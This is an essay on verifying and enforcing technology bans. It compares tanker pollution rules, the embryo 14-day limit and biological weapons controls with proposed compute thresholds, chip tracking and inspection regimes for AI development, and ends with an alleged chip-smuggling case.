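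Peaceful satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons. In 1966 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, and could use the same manoeuvre to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets kept asking to include the Space Shuttle, and the Americans had no good way to prove that it was harmless. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

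The 29 cases are limited evidence because Vaynman and Volpe graded each technology as high or low themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. Relations between the superpowers were also changing, although the satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the thaw in December 1979.

Inside one country, integration is a smaller obstacle. A licensing agency can make access a condition of the licence, so a company, unlike a sovereign state, can't refuse inspectors if it wants to operate. Firms still try to protect their secrets, as the chemical industry did when it pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiation of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

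Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. This prediction goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that only enable or improve weapons. They also assume that an agreement must separate military AI from civilian AI, but a rule could apply to both, as a compute threshold would. Lawmakers can choose which activity to forbid, even though they can't make two activities look different. Regulators of oil tankers got very different results from two such choices.

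### Two rules for the same oil

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo, or some 400 tons on an average voyage, had stuck to the tank walls, and the captain pumped the oily water overboard before the next port. This put a million tonnes or more of oil into the sea each year, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, a teaching case by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995).

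The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, addresses oil pollution from tankers with two sets of rules. The first limits what captains may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil. Further out, a tanker may release up to 60 litres of oil a mile, but no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole ballast voyage, which is under 7 tonnes for a ship that carries 100,000 tonnes.

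The other set specifies the equipment owners must install. Separate ballast tanks keep seawater away from the oil, and crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed at least one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed separate ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found much higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, even though the equipment rule cost shipowners more. Separate tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner, and most shipping states objected to them. The oil industry generally supported the discharge limits, and careful procedures could save $17,000 of oil a voyage. The contents page of Mitchell's book on the subject lists the discharge limits as "a failed strategy".

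His comparison is unusually informative because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and the regulated companies had strong economic reasons to break both. Careful procedures saved money by recovering oil, but the incentive to cheat remained because some of that oil probably belonged to the cargo's owner, and dumping was still the cheapest way for many captains to get rid of the waste.

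Separate tanks were much easier to check than discharge limits. A captain could discharge oil at night in the open ocean, so an aircraft or patrol ship had to be nearby to catch him. If he broke the 60-litre limit, only the country where the tanker was registered could prosecute. Inspectors at an oil-loading port could spot a breach of the total limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But an exporting country had little reason to delay a customer's ship over pollution somewhere else. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had separate tanks, and the port state could detain a ship without them.

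The rules also applied at different times. Older crude carriers made about 23 voyages a year, by a later American estimate, which would give a captain more than 500 opportunities over 25 years to break the discharge limits. The owner had one main opportunity to leave out the tanks, while the ship was being designed and built, and an inspector could find the violation before the ship had polluted anything. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) wrote that rules like the tank requirement "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

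### Who had to approve the ship

A captain could order a discharge on his own authority, but an owner who wanted a new tanker without separate ballast tanks needed a shipyard to build it, an insurer to cover it and usually a classification society to certify it. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them, often on behalf of governments. The US Coast Guard's *Rules for the Protection of the Marine Environment Relating to Tank Vessels* (2025) have a section on authorising them. Mitchell argues that the rule succeeded partly because it used these existing institutions, so governments didn't have to build a new inspectorate.

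A ban is harder to break when the violator needs several kinds of supplier, but less so when there are many suppliers of each kind. Suppose a shipowner needs a shipyard, a certifier and an insurer, and each firm has an independent 5% chance of being willing to break the rules. If there is one firm of each kind, the chance that all three are willing is 1 in 8,000. If there are 20 of each kind, the chance that the owner could find a willing one of every kind is about 26%.

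Competition between certifiers was a problem. A 1992 complaint in Maritime Reporter held that so many classification societies were competing so fiercely that a substandard ship could probably get a certificate from one of them. MARPOL limits what port inspectors can do about this, because they may check only that a certificate is valid unless there are clear grounds for doubting it. Seatrade Maritime reports that importing countries introduced their own port inspections because they no longer trusted flag states or the societies. Lax certifiers probably weakened the equipment rule less than they weakened rules on maintenance, since missing tanks are harder to overlook than corrosion.

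### What the tanks did for the sea

High compliance with an equipment rule is useful only if the equipment reduces pollution. Figures in the National Academies' *Inputs of Petroleum Hydrocarbons into the Oceans Due to Transportation Activities* suggest that this equipment did. The table gives estimates for the average crude oil carrier in 1999, with the figures for ships without separate tanks derived from the study's totals.

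| Crude oil carrier | Oil discharged per year if the crew complies | Oil discharged per year if the discharge monitor fails or the crew bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ballast tanks or double hull | 0.08 tonnes | 38 tonnes |
| Ballast carried in cargo tanks | about 8.5 tonnes | about 500 tonnes |

Even if its crew broke the discharge rules, a ship with separate tanks would therefore release about a thirteenth as much oil as a violator without them.

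The same study cites a 1990 estimate that 80% of the smallest tankers and 99% of the largest complied with the discharge limits, which complicates the claim that the limits failed. These figures were assumptions, though, and nobody had counted the discharges. Even high compliance can leave most of the pollution in place. Under the study's assumptions for 1999, about 8% of tankers broke the rules and released 81% of the oil.

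Other estimates are much higher. The OECD cited a study that put illegal routine discharges from ships at more than eight times the Exxon Valdez spill a year, or roughly 300,000 tonnes. The National Academies put tankers' discharges of cargo oil, including lawful ones, at about 36,000 tonnes. The two figures cover different ships and different kinds of oil, but the gap also reflects how hard it is to observe what ships do at sea.

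American power may explain some of the equipment rule's success. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more influence. The shipping states accepted separate tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. This pressure helps explain why the rule existed, but it explains less about why owners obeyed it better than the discharge limits, which the United States also supported.

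For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour and watch for its effects, because inspecting the technology itself would reveal too much. The tanker results raise some doubt about this advice, since the rule on behaviour was the weaker one. The advice seems sound if observers can trace an effect to whoever caused it and the world can tolerate the damage in the meantime. Observers often couldn't trace an oil slick to the ship responsible, and a catastrophic weapon would do too much damage to tolerate.

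### Fourteen days

Embryo research has a limit that is fairly easy to check. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that no laboratory should grow a human embryo for more than 14 days. At about that age the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People still disagree about when an embryo acquires moral importance, but laboratories can follow the limit by counting days.

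Parliament adopted the limit in the 1990 statute that created the HFEA. A laboratory may not keep an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day, not counting time in the freezer. Inspectors can compare the date the laboratory created each embryo with the date it destroyed or froze it, without having to judge what the scientists intended. Somebody could still falsify the dates, as He Jiankui falsified his ethics approval, but the laboratory would risk losing its licence for all its embryo work.

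For most of its history the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because embryos rarely survived much more than a week in a dish. The long record of compliance is therefore little evidence of whether researchers would obey the limit when they had a strong reason to break it. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Scientists now want to study the third and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail and some birth defects begin. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, leaving review committees to judge each proposal where national law allowed it. In late 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do.

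A 28-day limit would be just as easy to count. Embryo models, which researchers assemble from stem cells without an egg or sperm, are a more serious challenge. In 2023 a team at Israel's Weizmann Institute made models that resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days in culture. The models had skipped the earliest stages, so counting from the start of the experiment would have understated their age. Many laws also define an embryo in ways that may exclude models, as Britain's 1990 statute had seemed to exclude clones.

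British scientists responded in 2024 with a voluntary code under which a committee reviews each project and its proposed time limit. The rules can therefore change as the science does, but reviewers must decide how closely a model resembles an embryo. That takes much more judgement than an inspector needs to count days, and two committees could reasonably disagree.

### Biological weapons

Nobody has found a line between permitted and forbidden work on biological weapons that is both easy to check and close to the harm. A vaccine laboratory may need to grow the same bacterium as a weapons laboratory, in the same kind of fermenter. Researchers may also infect animals to test a vaccine, and can learn a good deal from this about the disease as a weapon. The difference may become clear only when somebody produces a large stock of the agent or loads it into a munition.

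The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided this difficulty by banning only use in war, which the victims could see. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned development, production and stockpiling. It allows microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so the same stock can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The convention has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe count it as the one agreement reached in the dead zone and think its verification problems support their theory.

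The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, which also did ordinary pharmaceutical work. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. States later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose secrets in biodefence and industry. Giving inspectors more access might make cheating easier to detect, but would also increase the risk of exposing secrets.

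After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors could enter Iraqi sites on terms that few governments would accept voluntarily, but visits alone did not disprove Iraq's claim that a site called Al Hakam was for producing animal feed. The site had in fact made anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors made progress by tracing purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes, far more than its hospitals could plausibly use, and couldn't account for much of it. In 1995 Iraq admitted having produced biological weapons agents.

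Accounting for materials helped inspectors establish what the site had been for, but it took them four years in a defeated country under sanctions. It would also have failed against a small programme, because bacteria multiply and a modest purchase of medium leaves no suspicious gap in the accounts. National agencies license laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, which helps prevent theft and careless work but offers much less protection if the government issuing the licences is the violator.

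A treaty that copied the tanker rule by forbidding visible equipment, such as fermenters above a certain size, would close vaccine factories and breweries, while a weapons programme could use several smaller fermenters. Requiring separate ballast tanks worked because oil reached the sea through a particular feature of the ship, which owners could change and still carry oil.

### What a simple line costs

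Any rule that an inspector can check quickly will forbid some harmless acts. A shipowner whose crews never spilled any oil still had to pay $5 million for separate tanks. A laboratory that could learn why pregnancies fail by keeping an embryo until day 16 has to destroy it on day 14, although nothing suggests that the extra two days would hurt anyone. The scientists and companies that obey such rules visibly lose research or money, so they have the best reasons to campaign against them.

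The line also misses some harmful acts. A tanker with all the required equipment can still dump oily washings, and a laboratory can perfect a method of editing embryos without growing one past the first week. The agency may record full compliance in both cases. If it judges its success by that record, it could be slow to notice that the harm now comes from acts the line doesn't cover.

People will also redesign their work to stay just inside the rule. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by tonnage and capped most other warships at 10,000 tons, with guns of no more than eight inches. Navies could verify much of this without inspections because warships were distinctive. The arms race then shifted to cruisers, which the treaty restricted less tightly, and navies competed to build the most powerful ones the cap allowed.

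An agency can respond by moving the line, adding another or forbidding everything it has not approved. Britain did the last of these when it limited fertility clinics to "permitted" embryos, which works because clinics need only a few kinds. In a field where most activity is harmless and changes every month, officials would have to approve an enormous amount of ordinary work. Setting the line well short of the danger leaves a margin for clever redesigns, but it also forbids more harmless work. That margin has to be wider when designs improve faster. A compute threshold would have the same problem, because algorithmic progress lets developers do more with less computation.

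## What an agency could license and inspect in AI development

A compute threshold is easier to inspect than most AI rules because calculations need chips, which take up space, use electricity and come from a supplier. The other inputs to an AI model leave less for an inspector to find.

### What goes into a model

Chips are the easiest input to count. Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers use for training, cost about $30,000 in 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or restricting such hardware. It explains that many proposals start with hardware because large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, states can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and a regulator can express the amount of computing as a number.

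Data centres can't be counted as exactly as chips, but large ones are hard to hide. A site with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually has a large footprint, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Intelligence services could probably find sites of about that size. The drafters are unsure whether sites with 1,000 chips could be found, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

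Electricity use is another clue. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and the utility company already meters the supply. But a meter can't show what the chips are calculating. Climate models and molecular simulations also run for long periods at high power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. A secret data centre could also be disguised as another industrial site. The drafters suggest inspecting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

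An agency has much less control over data, because developers can copy it easily. It can make applicants show their data before it approves a training run, but this doesn't affect people who never apply. Methods are even harder to withhold, because nobody can take back a published idea. The United States tried to keep some ideas secret from the start with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private person had worked it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a law is compatible with free speech.

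An agency could at least list researchers. The draft agreement estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. That is few enough for an agency to interview them and notice when they change jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment, is a precedent. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI, so a list of those most able to build a dangerous model today would miss newcomers who might learn to.

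### The chip supply chain

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can use it. One company designs it and another prints the circuits on silicon. A third makes the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it working. Other firms package the parts together, test them and build them into servers.

In 2025 several of these steps were chokepoints. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants could run the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominated the market for high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world made chips with features below 14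 nanometres, according to counts that Ansari still relied on in April 2026.

The draft treaty would have officials track every AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally sell each other finished chips, but sales of chip-making machinery would need approval from the treaty's governing council. The rule for machinery is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner's government has left the treaty.

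Inspectors could track chips with the same kind of bookkeeping they use for chemicals and uranium, but without the measurement errors that can hide a small theft. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so if 10,000 leave a factory and 9,990 arrive, ten are missing. To stop owners from writing off chips that still work, the draft treaty would count broken chips as functional until officials had certified their destruction. Bookkeeping is weaker for chips sold before the treaty, because officials would have to trace them through old sales records, and smugglers have had every reason to keep their purchases out of those records.

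Taiwan is an awkward case because many governments don't recognise it as a state, and it would probably not sign. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an arrangement with the United States. The drafters think a similar arrangement could work for chips.

The chokepoints may not last, as CFC production and uranium enrichment showed. China has invested heavily in its own chip industry, and the assessments Ansari collects disagree on its progress. One describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key segments, another says recent Chinese chips are catching up with recent Western designs, and a third expects China to need years, if not decades, to become independent. If Chinese firms could make enough good chips with their own machines, other countries could no longer restrict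 China's supply. Inspectors could still monitor Chinese factories, but only with China's consent.

### Why "no superintelligence" gives an inspector nothing to check

The draft agreement defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This makes the agreement's purpose clear, but inspectors cannot apply it as a rule, because they cannot tell from a half-finished training run whether the finished model will meet the definition. The drafters say that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, and an inspection after training would come too late to prevent the creation of a model that meets the definition.

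An agency could test models for dangerous abilities at intervals during training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue against using such tests to trigger a halt. Aviation regulators can estimate risks from a long record of accidents and known faults, but advanced AI has no comparable record, and tests cover only the dangers their designers thought of. They accept that compute is an indirect measure of risk, but prefer a compute threshold because officials can calculate it objectively and apply it before the dangerous ability appears.

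The draft treaty creates a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond its limits is aiming for superintelligence. Officials therefore have to prove only that the training run exceeded the size threshold, not what the developer intended or what the model would have become. Their task is roughly like that of a port inspector, who only has to check whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks.

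States have accepted numerical caps of this kind before. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which general-purpose models are subject to extra rules. However, Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

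### The draft's thresholds and its 16-chip rule

The draft treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need permission to train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone may train freely below 10²². Models that existed before the treaty may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. The drafters chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and because they expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect.

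Officials would struggle to enforce a limit on total computation without knowing who has enough chips to reach it. The draft therefore requires registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips share a building, have a fast enough connection or work on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford. Owners may keep their chips and use them remotely, but must house them in a declared facility. Each government would submit a register within 120 days and update it every 90 days, and anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice.

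The table shows why the drafters set the threshold at 16. The times come from the drafters and assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format. The power figures are the number of chips multiplied by 700 watts.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When officials should have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
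| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | 32 years | Never |

Someone with 16 chips would need two years to reach the forbidden level, long enough for a colleague to reveal the project or for the chips to become obsolete. The last column also shows a problem in the draft. Governments get 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the drafters' own timetable allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. A country could therefore be in breach without acting dishonestly, and its rivals would have to judge whether it was slow or cheating.

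By contrast, a centre with 100,000 chips, at the top of the table, is almost impossible to hide, but its operator could pass the threshold in an afternoon. An annual visit might be enough for a fertility clinic, but here it would almost never coincide with the violation. Officials would have to monitor large centres all the time.

### Inspectors in the building

For any training run that needs permission, the developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an officially approved list. A run that used a new technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

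For chips that run existing models, inspectors would rely on cruder checks. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and ask the operator to declare what each group of chips was doing. They could then rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft also suggests connecting chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training needs much more communication between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables can answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model. As with the ballast tanks, the equipment makes the violation difficult. This would stop working if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, as some are already doing with smaller ones.

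Some American industries already have permanent government inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is there. But these inspectors work for their own government. Governments would be much less comfortable with foreign inspectors in data centres used by their armed forces or intelligence services, so the draft agreement allows less intrusive methods there. This may be unavoidable, but it weakens the checks where a government could most easily hide a project.

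The research limits depend much more on judgement. Officials would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and would monitor the controlled work. Each country would need an agency that knows the researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from prohibited research. The drafters think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, which is plausible and fits the history of cloning. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI unnoticed.

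The draft borrows the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection for suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, the governing body. That decision requires consensus, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so the draft, read literally, would let either of them veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors, and would face at most 20 inspections a year. The draft anticipates that both powers will also run their own verification with spies and satellites, so administration would only supplement intelligence gathering on the question that matters most to each of them, which is whether the other is cheating.

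### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is only loosely related to danger, and people can exploit the gap. Ansari reports four loopholes that earlier researchers had identified:

- fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model
- reusing a large model, for instance by training a small one on its answers
- adding parameters to a model after its initial training
- spending more computation when the model runs

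Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is under 10²³, so the draft treaty would allow it, but the developer would need permission for anything above 10²². A developer can get round a rule that applies only to models on the market by training a large model, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a small one. The draft prevents this for new models by forbidding the large training run, but it can't do so for large models that already exist, many of which anyone can download. Limits on training don't address the fourth loophole, which is that a model can do better by spending longer on a problem, without more training.

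A low threshold also covers harmless work. A large model for self-driving cars or medical research might exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. The draft lets officials exempt such projects, but they must then judge each model's real purpose, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens when a developer crosses the threshold. In the EU, a threshold that is too low creates extra paperwork, so there is a case for raising it, and one proposal would raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's ceiling. The treaty's drafters fear that one mistake in the other direction could kill everybody, and they would accept a great deal of unnecessary prohibition to avoid it. People who think that outcome unlikely will find so much prohibition absurd, and better measurement of FLOP will not settle the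 disagreement.

Any threshold will also need regular revision as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad ability tests, with an expert panel lowering the limit when a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the council's approval.

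### Which checks exist

Proposals for controlling AI hardware often describe working tools and vague ideas in the same tone. Ansari sorts these tools and ideas by readiness, and the table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Checks |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing and usage records, coarse power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection, export controls, refusal of cloud service, licences based on reporting |
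| Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a registry of chips, location checks by signal delay, limits on networks between chips |
| Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant FLOP meters on chips, proof of how somebody trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically, chips with built-in networking limits |

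Software can already recognise AI training from its use of power, memory and the network. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody was trying to disguise the training. An operator might be able to hide it from the software, and nobody has systematically tested this. If the 5% error rate applied to lawful jobs, a data centre running 1,000 of them a day would also set off 50 false alarms.

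A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip could delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't make itself seem closer than it is. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, making this one of the cheapest ways to detect that somebody has moved a chip to another country.

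Counting the calculations on the chip itself would be more useful for enforcing a threshold. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. One alternative is to scatter about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each designed to stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. They would take up less than 1% of the chip. Another is to put a separate processor in a sealed case. The processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and would destroy its secret keys if anyone broke the seal. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them. If work had begun in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

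Proof of training would let an inspector check a training run after it had finished. The chips would save copies of the model at intervals, each with a code that reveals whether the copy was later changed. The inspector would repeat a few stretches of the training and check whether they led from one saved copy to the next. If the developer had claimed a small run but done a large one, the saved copies shouldn't match the claimed training. Researchers have described the idea but still need a version that is secure and efficient enough to use on a large model.

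How tough these devices need to be depends on who is trying to defeat them. A company that wants to avoid a licence will mostly look for flaws in the software, and existing security features can make that expensive. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A better option for a state would be to plant a flaw at the factory that affects a whole production run. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, following the model of the IAEA, which uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

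The checks that are ready now are mostly ones a national regulator would use on companies it can already fine or close, while those that two suspicious governments would want to use on each other are mostly still only proposals. The draft treaty would station inspectors on site until the hardware is ready, which avoids the technical problem but adds the cost of their wages.

### What the inspections would cost

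The most relevant published comparison is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which makes rough calculations for rules on large-scale training in data centres. Baker concluded that direct inspection costs, including interruptions to the sites, would be lower than or similar to those that states already accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But he assumed that devices on the chips would do much of the monitoring and that inspectors would check that nobody had removed or altered them, so inspectors would have more to do without the devices.

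A rough estimate for the more labour-intensive version needs four assumptions, all open to dispute:

- The regime monitors 700 sites, about as many as the nuclear facilities that the IAEA covers.
- Two inspectors are on duty at every site day and night, which takes about ten people once shifts and holidays are included.
- Each inspector costs $250,000 a year with travel and housing.
- Cameras, sensors and their maintenance cost $1 million a year per site.

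Each site then costs $3.5 million a year, and the whole system, with 7,000 inspectors, costs about $2.5 billion. If each site instead had two resident inspectors working ordinary hours, as American nuclear plants do, the total would be about $1 billion, but a large data centre could pass the threshold in one night while the inspectors were away.

Round-the-clock inspection would cost more relative to the hardware at small sites than at large ones. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and inspection would add roughly 0.1% of that a year. For 1,000 chips it would add about 11%, and for 100 chips a year of inspection would cost more than the hardware did. This is a strong practical reason to move small clusters into shared facilities, whether or not doing so also makes them easier to find.

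The estimate leaves out a ban's larger expenses and losses. Governments might have to compensate owners whose chips they moved or bought, and intelligence services would need more staff. Above all, the world would lose the benefits the forbidden models could have brought. The draft agreement acknowledges this loss, and also that the United States would lose its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. A few billion dollars for inspectors is unlikely to decide whether a government thinks the ban is worthwhile.

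### Is AI development unverifiable?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". He argues that weapons programmes need facilities and materials that outsiders can observe, whereas AI development happens in software. Developers can copy a model instantly and train in secret, and nobody can test for a dangerous ability without first building a system that might have it. If he is right, an agency could do little more than check whether developers who volunteered for inspection were telling the truth.

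Dasdan is right about copying, and his point about testing is a good reason to prefer a compute threshold to a ban defined by outcome. But his paper doesn't take into account the scale of the training that would have to be kept secret. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 12 days, at a site drawing 70 megawatts for the chips alone, with billions of dollars of equipment from a handful of suppliers. Hiding that would be much harder than hiding a centrifuge plant, which can run on a single diesel generator. Dasdan's own figure for the cost of frontier development, hundreds of millions of dollars, also suggests that it would leave invoices.

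The comparison with weapons also overstates how easy weapons are to observe. Dasdan counts biological weapons as observable because they need facilities, but the Soviet and Iraqi programmes both used facilities that passed for civilian ones. Baker found that the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons had no known major failures, while a weaker predecessor, designed around declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Verifiability therefore seems to depend a great deal on the quality of the verification system, not just on the technology. Baker's optimism about AI covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, and it assumes that governments first develop secure ways to inspect them, which by Ansari's ratings they have yet to do.

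Dasdan's claim is much closer to the truth for small runs. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings could supply without anyone noticing. Satellites and electricity records would not help officials find such a cluster, so they would have to rely on sales records, informers and chance discoveries. The draft treaty allows clusters of this size because they are too slow to do much harm with 2025 methods.

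Mid-sized clusters are the hardest cases. A hundred chips need only 70 kilowatts and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. A thousand could do it in 12 days, and the drafters aren't sure anyone could find the site. A licensed company would probably register a cluster of that size rather than risk its licence, but a government that had decided to cheat could put one in a military building, which inspectors would need permission to enter.

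## How existing controls on AI have been enforced

No government has yet tried to register every sizeable cluster of AI chips. The closest precedents are American limits on where chips may be sent and European duties on companies that provide powerful models. Neither bans AI development, and the main European enforcement powers are only a few months old, so these controls are an imperfect test of whether a ban could be enforced.

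A control on AI can fail because a violation leaves no evidence that an inspector could find. That weakness comes from the technology, and a government may be unable to do much about it. A control can also fail when evidence exists but nobody is looking for it, nobody has to report it or no official can act on it. In those cases, a government that wanted to enforce the control better could do so with more staff or a different law.

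### American chips in China

Whether a product needs an American export licence depends on whether it is on a control list and which country it is going to. If it needs one, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. Servers with Nvidia's advanced chips need a licence for China but not for Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). An exporter who names a buyer in Malaysia doesn't have to apply, so the bureau has no application to review before the goods leave.

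Prosecutors say that Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, exploited this gap. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that he told American manufacturers his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China, where the buyers included the government. One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China. In 2024 Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms.

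If these allegations are true, purchase orders, bank transfers and an email to a foreign government all recorded parts of the servers' route, so the servers were not especially hard to trace. But no American official had to approve the sale, the packing list showed only the first leg, and detectives put the records together later. The main weaknesses were the licensing rule and how little anyone checked after delivery.

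The delay also let the buyers get most of the use they wanted from the chips. Prosecutors date the shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the buyers would have had the chips for at least 21 months by the time of the arrest, a large part of the chips' useful life. Lui could go to prison for 20 years, which may deter other dealers, but an American court can't punish the Chinese government or undo the computing it has already done.

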